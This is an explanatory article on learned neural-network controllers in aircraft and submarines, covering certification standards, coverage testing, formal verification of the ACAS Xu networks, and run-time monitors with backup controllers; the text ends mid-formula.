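# Learned controllers in aircraft and submarines: safety, supervision and liability

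## Learned controllers in aircraft and submarines, and the safety standard they must meet

A learned controller is a part of a vehicle's steering system that gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation, rather than from rules engineers wrote by hand. It is usually a neural network, which computes its outputs through a long series of multiplications and additions. A training program adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Researchers and manufacturers have put such controllers into jets, small drones, stratospheric balloons and underwater vehicles, mostly for tests, because training can handle problems that are hard to reduce to equations. However, aviation authorities' safety checks assume that designers can explain every part of a design, and nobody can explain a trained network that way. Regulators therefore need other evidence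 that the vehicle is safe, and courts and commanders must decide who is responsible when it causes harm.

Many vehicles labelled "AI" fly or dive on conventional autopilots and use trained components for other tasks, such as recognising objects in camera or sonar images. The label is therefore a poor guide to safety, which depends on which part of the vehicle was trained and what that part can move.

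### Control loops

An autopilot works by repeated correction. Take an airliner that has to hold its nose at a set angle above the horizon. Sensors measure the actual angle, a computer subtracts it from the target, and the difference determines how far to move the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail. A simple version of the rule is:

δ = K(θ* − θ) − Dq

Here δ is the elevator movement (positive when it raises the nose), θ* is the target angle, θ is the measured angle, and q is how fast the nose is rising. K and D are fixed numbers, called gains, that an engineer chooses. If K is 0.5 and the nose is 4 degrees too low and not moving, the elevator moves 2 degrees. As the nose rises, the error shrinks and the second term reduces the elevator movement before the nose reaches the target, so that it does not overshoot. The computer repeats this calculation many times a second.

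A submarine holding its depth needs two such loops, one inside the other. Suppose the target depth is 100 metres and the pressure sensor reads 104. The outer loop converts the 4-metre error into a target angle, say 6 degrees bow-up. The inner loop then moves the stern planes, the horizontal fins at the back, until the hull reaches that angle. As the boat rises, the outer loop reduces the target angle until the boat is level at 100 metres. Aircraft use the same structure. The inner loop keeps the vehicle stable by adjusting control surfaces and motors, and must run fast. The outer loop sets the course, the height or depth, and any manoeuvres, and can run more slowly.

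In this arrangement, a trained network can turn camera, radar or sonar data into a measurement, such as the position of a runway. Conventional loops still steer, so strictly speaking the controller is not learned, but it will steer towards the wrong place if the network gets the runway's position wrong. A network can also replace the outer loop. It then takes in positions and speeds and outputs a course or a manoeuvre, which an ordinary inner loop carries out. Engineers can clip the network's output to fixed limits, such as 30 degrees of bank.

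The most fundamental change is to replace the formula above with a network that moves the surfaces or thrusters directly. A modest network might have twelve inputs (angles, rates and speeds), two layers of 64 artificial neurons and four outputs. It would have 5,252 adjustable numbers, compared with two in the pitch rule. An error in its output reaches the fins almost at once.

### How the training works, and when it stops

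In supervised learning, engineers collect examples of inputs paired with the right answers, such as photographs of runways with the runway's true position marked. The training program adjusts the weights to minimize the average error over those examples. Engineers usually train perception networks this way, and they can train a controller this way too if they have recordings of a good pilot for it to copy.

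In reinforcement learning, the controller acts in a simulator, a formula scores each step, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the total score, so nobody has to supply the correct actions. For the submarine, the score for one step might be minus the square of the depth error, minus a small penalty for moving the hydroplanes. The controller can learn manoeuvres that no pilot demonstrated, but it can also learn ones that score well because the formula omits something or the simulator models the water incorrectly.

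With either method, engineers normally freeze the weights before the vehicle goes into service. An adaptive controller instead keeps changing its own settings in operation, for example to compensate for a damaged wing. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), makes this its main distinction, using "learned AI" for systems that stay fixed in operation and "learning AI" for those that keep changing. A network trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen counts as learned AI, even though it was trained by trial and error.

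A manufacturer can test a frozen controller before release, and if it later retrains the controller on data from service, the new version goes through safety assurance again. The FAA points out that nobody can qualify each version of a system that keeps learning, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The agency treats that as a research topic. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, exclude online learning because the aircraft would be running a model that nobody had verified. Even with a frozen controller, operating conditions can change from those covered in training.

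### Air and water

Much of the engineering carries over from aircraft to submarines, but the consequences of a bad command and the chances that a person can step in are different.

| | Aircraft | Underwater vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | Everyone aboard, people on the ground, other aircraft | The crew, if there is one; otherwise mainly nearby ships and divers |
| Radio contact | Usually continuous, though jamming or terrain can cut it | Almost none when submerged; slow acoustic links instead |
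| Navigation | Satellite positioning, with inertial sensors behind it | No satellite signal; the position estimate drifts until the vehicle surfaces or picks up a beacon |
| Time to react | From under a second near the ground to minutes at cruising height | Often minutes for a slow survey vehicle; under a minute for a fast submarine in a dive |
| Safe fallback state | None for a fixed-wing aircraft short of landing; some drones can hover or use a parachute | Stop and float up, if the vehicle is buoyant and nothing is overhead |

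Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message to a vehicle 3 kilometres away and its reply take at least four seconds, and the link carries little data. A supervisor on a ship therefore cannot correct an inner control loop. However, some uncrewed vehicles can escape danger by switching off their motors and rising, which no airliner can do. A crewed submarine at speed can quickly run out of depth in which to recover. At 20 knots and 20 degrees bow-down, it descends about 3.5 metres a second and uses up a 200-metre depth margin in just under a minute.

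As of late 2026, the clearest public example of a learned controller in a full-size jet is the X-62A, a modified F-16 on which networks trained by reinforcement learning have flown combat manoeuvres with safety pilots aboard. Collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters, are harder to classify. Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, reported that the Air Force had used an F-22 to control one in flight, but an aircraft can take such orders with or without a trained network, and the makers have disclosed little about which parts of their software were trained. In airliners, the FAA credits machine learning with the risk models in ACAS X, the newest collision-avoidance standard. This uses the term loosely, since the core of ACAS X is a table that its developers computed in advance by optimisation.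 Under water, ordinary survey vehicles hold depth and course with conventional control loops and use trained networks mainly to interpret sonar images. The makers of the large uncrewed submarines now reaching navies say much more about endurance and payload than about how the steering works.

### EASA's four levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by what it leaves for a person to do. EASA (2026), in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, lists four levels:

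- Level 0: the system gathers and analyses information automatically, with no direct contact with an end user and no link to a decision.
- Level 1: it assists a person, who takes in the information and decides.
- Level 2: it cooperates with a person, and makes decisions or takes actions automatically under that person's oversight.
- Level 3: it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

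The levels don't depend on how a system was trained or how dangerous a mistake would be. A learned pitch controller in an airliner with two attentive pilots would be Level 2, although its failure could kill everyone aboard. A small survey drone that flies over a field alone could be Level 3 and endanger almost nobody. EASA has no authority over submarines, but an uncrewed submarine out of contact for a week would plainly be Level 3 on this scale. Guidance has covered the levels in order, starting with assistance, and EASA did not publish a draft covering Level 3 and reinforcement learning until June 2026 (EASA, 2026).

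### One failure in a billion hours

Danger is rated on its own scale, which is much older than machine learning. The FAA's guidance on systems in large aircraft, *AC 25.1309-1B* (2024), bases the probability of failure that a designer may accept on how severe the failure would be. Severity also determines the design assurance level, which sets how rigorously developers must work on the software and hardware involved.

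| Severity | Typical effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour | Usual design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | B |
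| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |

The billion comes from a short calculation that British regulators made for Concorde and then carried into their general rules. They took the rate of severe accidents at the time to be about one per million flight hours and put roughly a tenth of those down to aircraft systems. That gave a ceiling of one per 10 million hours for all system failures together. Checking the sum of every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

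10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The figure therefore applies to each type of catastrophic failure, averaged over the life of a fleet. It is not a forecast of how often airliners crash. Meeting the figure by calculation is not enough, because the FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, whatever its probability, and will not accept the calculated number if experience shows that the event can happen.

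The arithmetic suits parts that wear out or break, but not design mistakes, because a program with a mistake in it gives the same wrong result every time the triggering conditions return. The FAA therefore defines "errors" separately from "failures". For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts disciplined development as the safeguard and expects more discipline where the consequences would be more severe. A frozen network that gives a bad command on an unusual input behaves much more like a program with a design mistake than like a broken part, so the development checks have to guard against such commands.

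That burden depends on where the learned component sits in the vehicle. Durand and colleagues, who worked on autonomous flight at the company Xwing and at Stanford University, give an illustrative hazard analysis for an automatic landing. They class an erroneous pitch angle as catastrophic (level A), with a limit of one in a billion per approach. They class failure to detect the runway as only major (level C), with a limit of one in 10,000, because their network does not operate the controls and conventional software bounds and monitors its output. That reasoning would not apply to a network that moved the elevator itself.

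Requirements are less strict for smaller aircraft. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for a system whose failure could cause loss of control of a small drone. The aviation figures do not apply to submarines, which navies and classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships, approve under their own rules.

### Why a trained network breaks the chain from requirement to code

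DO-178C, a standard that both the FAA and EASA accept, sets the development checks for aircraft software. Its central idea is tracing. Developers must link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and the test results, as Durand and colleagues describe. Following the links from requirements to code shows that the programmers forgot no requirement, and following them back shows that all of the code has a purpose.

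Suppose a submarine must never pitch more than 20 degrees. For a conventional controller, the designer refines this into a requirement to limit the requested pitch angle to 20 degrees before it reaches the inner loop. A programmer implements the limit in two lines of code, and a tester enters a request for 35 degrees and checks that 20 comes out. An inspector can trace every step from the requirement to the test in a few minutes.

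With the network of 5,252 numbers, the requirement at the top of the path is as clear as before, but no engineer can derive detailed requirements for the weights. In the FAA's account, the trained algorithm itself takes the place of those lower-level requirements, and nobody can show that it covers the higher-level ones.

The code that runs a network is short and repetitive. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, sets negative totals to zero and passes them on. Developers can trace and test this code in the ordinary way, which establishes that the computer carries out the network correctly. This doesn't show that the network steers safely, because its behavior depends on the weights, and the same code would run a network that steers well or one that dives into the seabed.

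Durand and colleagues give three reasons why the weights are hard to trace. First, a large model has millions of weights and uses different subsets for different inputs, so nobody can isolate the effect of one. Second, the values come from data rather than from physics or a requirement, so someone would have to trace the data as well. Third, the intermediate quantities a network computes often correspond to nothing an engineer can name. Tracing from a weight back to a requirement fails too. An inspector can ask a programmer what a stray line of code is for and have it deleted, but nobody can sensibly say what the 3,107th weight is for.

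FAA regulations require a system to perform its intended function and to keep the effects of failure acceptable. The FAA expects these requirements to work for learned AI too, but it finds the supporting guidance inadequate.

### Why structural coverage says little

As a second safeguard under DO-178C, developers measure structural coverage, which is the share of the program that the tests exercised. According to an FAA research report on aviation software, this is meant to measure how complete the tests are and help show that the program has no unintended function. A line that no test reached points either to a missing test or to code that should not be there.

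The test coverage requirements get stricter from level C to level A. At level C, the tests must execute every statement, and at level B they must also take every decision both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program raises the landing gear when the lever is up and the aircraft is airborne, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and two with only one of them true. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst, is NASA's guide to this measure.

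A network has hardly any decisions of this kind. Every input passes through every layer, so a single test case can execute all the code and give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace) point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025).

Researchers have tried to adapt structural coverage to neural networks by measuring neurons instead of lines of code. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares several attempts. The simplest is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. A stricter group of metrics, modeled on the level A measure, requires tests in which each neuron in one layer independently affects each neuron in the next. These metrics are appealing because certification engineers already know how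 to use such numbers.

The simple version, neuron coverage, is very easy to satisfy because each neuron only has to be on once. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons, and its own tests needed only two inputs to reach 100% in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Faulty behaviour in unusual cases still turned up after that. These were image classifiers, but controllers have the same problem. The first layer of the steering network above has 64 neurons that can be on or off. With twelve inputs, they can form up to about 4 trillion different patterns, each of which gives the next layer a different formula to work with. A handful of tests may complete neuron coverage while trying very few of these patterns.

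The stricter measures require more tests, but they still do not show which situations have been tested. Coverage is informative for ordinary code because a programmer wrote each branch to handle some situation, so an untested branch means an untested situation. Neurons do not correspond to situations in this way, so tests could cover every neuron without including a gusting crosswind with a frozen speed sensor.

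Neural networks can still be used in some aircraft systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins that recommends cruising heights to pilots. The company and the FAA agreed on a method for approving it at level D. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) finds that conventional assurance has worked up to level C for selected applications, such as recognising runway signs, but concludes that it is insufficient above that level. These networks are used for advice or perception, whereas a learned inner loop in an airliner would be a level A item.

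One response is to treat the network as a black box and measure its performance. Durand and colleagues propose to keep strict control of the finished model and of a test set that its developers never see, and to estimate the probability of failure across the whole operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system has to work. This is realistic for their runway detector, because showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 approaches takes about 30,000 representative approaches without a failure. Showing with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, equivalent to a thousand aircraft flying day and night for more than 300 years.

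## What mathematical proof can show about a neural network controller

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, whereas a test checks one input at a time. The best-known trial of such proofs concerns ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Like the rest of ACAS X, ACAS Xu runs on precomputed tables, not on a learned controller, but researchers trained a set of small networks to replace the tables. Developers of proof tools have used those networks as test cases ever since.

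### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu works in the outer loop, where it picks a turn that should keep the aircraft clear of an intruder. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the original table. Seven quantities define a situation: the distance to the intruder (ρ), its direction (θ), its heading relative to the aircraft's own (ψ), the two speeds (v_own and v_int), the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (τ), and the previous advice. For each of 120 million combinations, the table holds a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees a second), and a strong turn left or right (3 degrees a second). In flight, the computer finds the combination nearest to the current situation and picks the advice with the best score.

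The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, even after its designers had thinned it by a factor of 180. Older certified aircraft computers need something smaller than about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and his colleagues therefore used supervised learning to train one large network on the table's scores. It needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. They then trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Only one of these runs in any given situation, so the delay disappeared.

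Each small network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs five scores, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score. The versions that proof tools use have six layers of 50 neurons each and 13,305 adjustable numbers. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks let the aircraft come dangerously close in 1.45 of every 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. Julian and colleagues note that such simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every situation.

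### Stating a property and proving it

To prove that a network is safe, an engineer first has to write down what "safe" means as inequalities. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten such properties for ACAS Xu. The third says that if an intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never outputs "clear of conflict". In symbols, if

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960

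then

y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right)

where each y is a score, distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians (0.06 is about 3.4 degrees). A solver searches for a violation, meaning an input within these ranges for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it can show that no such input exists, the property holds.

The neurons make this search hard. Each one is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive total unchanged ("on") and turns a negative total into zero ("off"). If the solver fixes every neuron as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods handle quickly. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. In practice,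 a solver can rule out most combinations without examining them.

A network with two neurons shows how. Suppose it converts a submarine's depth error x (in metres, positive when the boat is too deep) into a requested bow-up angle y (in degrees):

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 3)

y = 2h₁ − 2h₂

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 6 degrees for any error between −10 and 10 metres. The solver starts with bounds. Since h₁ lies between 0 and 10 and h₂ between 0 and 7, y cannot exceed 2 × 10 − 2 × 0 = 20. That bound is too loose, because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, and no single depth error produces both. The solver therefore splits on the second neuron:

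- If it is off, x is at most 3, so h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 3. Then y is at most 6.
- If it is on, x is at least 3, so the first neuron must be on too. Then y = 2x − 2(x − 3), which is exactly 6.

The property holds in both cases, so it holds for every depth error in the range. Two neurons have four on/off combinations, but the bounds removed the need to split on the first neuron in either case. If the engineer had asked for a limit of 5 degrees, the second case would have given a counterexample, such as x = 4.

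### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, delays splitting. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables, allows them to be inconsistent temporarily, and corrects the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits on a neuron only after five corrections have failed to make its input and output consistent. Katz and colleagues found that once Reluplex had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds often determined all the others.

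| Property | Networks tested | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear" score stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 3 hours |
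| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not given |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
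| 10. Intruder far away, at high speeds: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

In total, Reluplex proved 130 of 171 cases, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. The refuted cases involved two properties. The researchers decided that the failures of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The failure of property 8 was a real fault. The network's advice differed from the table's, and the researchers planned to retrain the network to correct this.

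At two of the five sample points tested, changing the inputs by up to 0.05 could change the advice, but changing them by up to 0.025 could not.

### Network verification in 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, still uses these networks, and its cases now include tests of the first four properties on all 45 of them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 13 tools settled all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47. The leading tools use graphics processors to calculate bounds, and they work through many splits in parallel.

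These times probably overstate how fast the tools would be on new problems, because the ACAS Xu networks and properties have been public since 2017 and developers have had years to tune their tools to them. This concern remains even though entrants in 2025 had to fix their settings before the organisers released the final test sets, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Larger networks remain difficult. The best tool in 2026 settled 38 of 60 deliberately hard cases involving image classifiers.

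A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one result in the main track that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although one tool with a software bug produced most of these. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second overall and had no incorrect results. The organisers' long-term aim is for every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

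### From the network to the moving vehicle

The ACAS Xu proofs establish what advice the network gives in a situation, but not that an aircraft following the advice will avoid the intruder, which Katz and colleagues leave to future work. To check this, engineers use reachability analysis, which models the controller and the vehicle together. The analysis starts with a set of possible positions and speeds and works out every command the network could give for them. It then applies the equations of motion to find every state the vehicle could be in one step later, and repeats the process. If none of these sets includes a collision, the vehicle is safe for that number of steps, assuming the equations are right.

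The exact sets quickly become too complicated to calculate, so tools enclose them in simpler shapes. This over-approximation errs on the safe side because it includes every state that can occur, but it also includes some that cannot. These extra states carry over into the next step and produce more.

Suppose a network halves a submarine's depth error x at each step by giving a command u = −0.5x, which changes the error to x + u. If the error starts within 1 metre of zero, it will be within about a millimetre after ten steps. But a tool that stores only a separate range for each quantity adds the range of x, −1 to 1, to the range of u, −0.5 to 0.5, and gets −1.5 to 1.5 for the new error. This range grows by half at every step and reaches about 58 metres either way after ten. The tool cannot prove that the boat is safe, even though the boat is settling on its target depth.

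A better tool keeps track of how x and u are related. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses shapes called zonotopes, which express each quantity as a sum of shared unknowns. If x = e and u = −0.5e, where e is the same unknown in both, the sum is 0.5e and the range shrinks as it should. With a real network, the relationship between x and u changes slope wherever a neuron switches on or off, so approximating it adds error at each step. Engineers can reduce the error by dividing the starting set into smaller boxes, but dividing the range of each of six variables into ten would make a million boxes.

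Sometimes a proof needs to examine only one step of the vehicle's motion. In the example, any error within 1 metre leads to an error within half a metre at the next step, so a boat that starts within 1 metre of its target depth will always stay within that distance. VNN-COMP includes 12 cases of this type, from control tasks with two to six variables. In 2026, three tools settled all of them, proving six and refuting six.

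The aircraft problems in the competition are also small. In one, the tools must show that a controller keeps a simplified drone, which moves in two dimensions, stable throughout a region around its balance point. In another, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images, and the tools must show that the network's output stays within a margin of a simple linear formula. A reachability analysis can then use the formula and the margin in place of the network.

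### Rounding, images and vehicle models

Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0 instead of 1. If the computer subtracts first, it gets 1, so the result can depend on the order of the operations.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point errors can invalidate a proof. They developed an efficient method to find inputs that violated a verifier's guarantee, and built networks that made another type of verifier give wrong results. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that rounding in Reluplex meant its results were not fully guaranteed. The competition's organisers now check counterexamples on one fixed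 software setup, and concede that another setup could give a different verdict on a borderline case.

Rounding error is a serious objection to such proofs, but engineers can address it. Jia and Rinard conclude that verifiers must model rounding accurately or conservatively, for example by always rounding upper bounds up. Engineers can also require a safety margin much larger than any possible rounding error. The aircraft should then run the network on the same software and hardware that the analysis assumed.

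Images are harder, because nobody can write inequalities that describe every picture of a runway. Researchers usually prove something narrower, for example that a network's answer stays the same if no pixel in a particular photograph changes by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. Such a proof does not cover fog or a wet runway. For the taxiing aircraft, researchers trained a second network to generate camera images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other changes in the scene. They then joined it to the controller to form a single network with only four inputs. A proof about this combined network covers every image the generator can produce, but real cameras may produce others.

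An incorrect vehicle model can undermine a proof about the closed loop in the same way. In the drone problem, the equations of motion are a small trained network that approximates the physics. In the submarine example, if a current pushed the boat 0.6 metres deeper at every step and the engineer had left it out of the model, an error of 1 metre would become 1.1 metres and eventually approach 1.2, outside the range the engineer had proved. The proof would still hold with a current of up to 0.5 metres a step included in the model, but the engineer would need to know how strong the current can get.

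### Proving the wrong property

A correct proof can also be about something that matters little. Property 3 covers two aircraft at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet a second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The 42 proofs show that the networks do not give absurd advice at the last moment, but not that the warnings come early enough to prevent a collision.

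Some of the properties were false for the original lookup tables. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, converted the advice in the tables into diagrams of yes/no decisions, without approximation, and checked the properties on those. Properties 5 and 7 each failed in two of the five tables, one for each previous advisory. Reluplex had tested these properties only on networks for a different previous advisory, so its results do not contradict the tables. But retraining all the networks to satisfy property 5 would make them less faithful to the tables.

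The properties also cover only a small part of the networks' behaviour. When Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables, the advice matched in 92 to 99% of situations where the table's advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of those where it was a turn. Julian and colleagues had found 90 to 94% agreement on turns for their single large network. A different turn is not necessarily dangerous, and the small networks did about as well as the table in simulation, but the proofs do not cover most of these differences.

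A network may no longer be necessary for this task. The diagrams take up less than 3 megabytes per table, compared with 944 for the original, and give exactly the same advice. However, they leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs when there is more than one intruder.

### Failures that tests would miss

The main argument for proof is that it can exclude faults too rare for testing to find. Suppose a network with five inputs fails only when each input falls within a band one-hundredth as wide as its full range. The faulty region is 0.01⁵, or one ten-billionth, of all possible inputs. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it, but a solver would either find it or prove it does not exist. Katz and colleagues make a similar argument about earlier certification work on collision avoidance, which relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

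Proof is most useful for controllers with a few physically meaningful inputs, such as distances and speeds. If a command only has to stay within a limit, a line of ordinary code can enforce that more easily. Proof is more useful when the right command depends on the situation, such as when an aircraft has to turn away from an intruder. Engineers can also apply proof to a simple backup controller instead of the network.

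When a property fails, the solver returns an input that violates it, as Reluplex did with property 8. The engineer can add that case to the training data, but retraining changes the weights, which invalidates the earlier proofs. Repeating them would have taken days in 2017, but the best tools of 2026 can check all 186 ACAS Xu cases in at most six hours.

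## Monitors and backup controllers that limit a learned controller

Engineers have to repeat proofs about a network whenever they retrain it, and they cannot yet produce such proofs for the largest networks. Run-time assurance avoids both problems because it does not require proofs about the network. A simpler, trusted monitor sits between the network and the control surfaces. It blocks any command that would leave the vehicle unable to stay within its limits, and a backup controller takes over. Engineers then need strong evidence only about the monitor and the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that checking these two parts does not get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the checks when they change that controller.

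### How the monitor decides

Many times a second, a typical system goes through four steps:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and outputs a command, such as "keep descending".
2. The monitor calculates where the vehicle would be a moment later if it carried out the command.
3. From that point, the monitor simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a pull-up, and checks that the vehicle would stay within every limit until it was safe.
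4. If it would, a switch passes on the network's command unchanged. If not, the backup controller takes over, or a filter alters the command just enough to keep the vehicle safe.

The third step matters most, because breaking a limit can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the vehicle in the smaller set of situations from which the backup can still save it.

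Engineers can also calculate the boundary of that set in advance, so the onboard computer only has to check which side of it the vehicle is on. This check is quick, but the boundary becomes too hard to calculate for complex vehicles. Simulating the backup controller in flight avoids the calculation, although the prediction gets less accurate the further ahead it runs. The simulated manoeuvre also has to end in a safe state, which for a fixed-wing aircraft might be circling well above the ground.

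### Pulling out of a dive

Suppose a network is flying an aircraft that is descending at 100 metres a second. The backup levels the wings and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. Gravity cancels one of the five, which leaves a net upward acceleration of about 40 m/s². One second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of the pull-up. The height needed to level off is

vt + v²/2a = 100 × 1 + 100²/(2 × 40) = 100 + 125 = 225 metres

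where v is the descent speed, t the delay and a the net acceleration. The aircraft loses the first 100 metres during the delay and the other 125 while the pull-up brings the descent to a halt. The monitor must therefore act above 225 metres. If it checks ten times a second, it needs another 10 metres, because the aircraft can fall that far between two checks.

Small errors in the inputs use up a lot of height:

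| Error | Height really needed | Shortfall if the monitor acts at 225 m |
|---|---|---|
| The delay is 1.5 seconds, not 1 | 275 m | 50 m |
| The aircraft is descending at 110 m/s, not 100 | 261 m | 36 m |
| The pull-up gives 30 m/s², not 40 | 267 m | 42 m |
| The altimeter reads 30 m too high | 225 m, but the aircraft is at 195 m | 30 m |

With the extra half-second of delay, the aircraft would still be descending at 63 metres a second when it hit the ground. If the delay, the speed and the altimeter reading were all wrong by these amounts at once, the monitor would have to act at an indicated altitude of 346 metres. A careful designer therefore assumes a range for each quantity and uses reachability analysis instead of checking a single predicted path.

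### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Monitors and backup controllers predate the current interest in neural networks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues write in *ASTM F3269* that Seto and others introduced the name "Simplex architecture" in 1998 for a design that pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, more trustworthy one. Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 and described it as "using simplicity to control complexity". Later researchers added layers so that the inner loop, guidance and mission planning could each have a monitor and a backup.

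ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, turned the idea into a standard, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only the flight behaviour of uncrewed aircraft. The current edition, F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), can cover functions other than flight control, and ASTM says that parts of it may suit crewed aircraft too.

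F3269 divides the system into an unassured "complex function", which can be a neural network, and several trusted parts around it. An input manager checks the sensor data, a safety monitor checks for misbehaviour, and a switch selects either the complex function or one of the backups, called recovery functions. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, explain two rules that determine how much work this saves.

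The monitor, the switch and the backup controller must meet the design assurance level that the network's job would have required. If the network moves an airliner's elevator, that is level A. Engineers still have to do the assurance work, but they do it on conventional code, which they can trace, instead of on the network's weights.

The second rule is that a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour, and a backup must be able to keep the aircraft safe, at every speed, height and attitude at which the network is allowed to fly. If the pull-up works only above 70 metres a second, engineers must either add a backup for lower speeds or keep the network from flying that slowly.

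In return, developers can update the network after certification with few changes to the approval. One of the standard's examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, backed up first by an automatic system and then by the pilot. The FAA's objection that nobody can qualify every version of such a system is weaker here, because the monitor enforces the same limits whatever the network's weights are.

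If the network gives a potentially fatal command once in 1,000 hours, the monitor and backup can fail to deal with such a command only once in a million times to meet the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This rough calculation assumes that they are no more likely to fail when the network does. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report that assessed run-time assurance alongside other methods, still recommends new standards and certification processes written for AI.

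### Control barrier functions

A simple switch is abrupt. In the dive, it does nothing at 226 metres and orders a full pull-up at 225. A control barrier function applies the same idea gradually. To keep the formulas short, assume that the pull-up now starts without delay. The engineer defines a quantity h, the spare height:

h = z − v²/80

Here z is the aircraft's height and v²/80 is the height that a full pull-up would use. While h is zero or more, the backup can still save the aircraft. The filter then enforces

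dh/dt ≥ −αh

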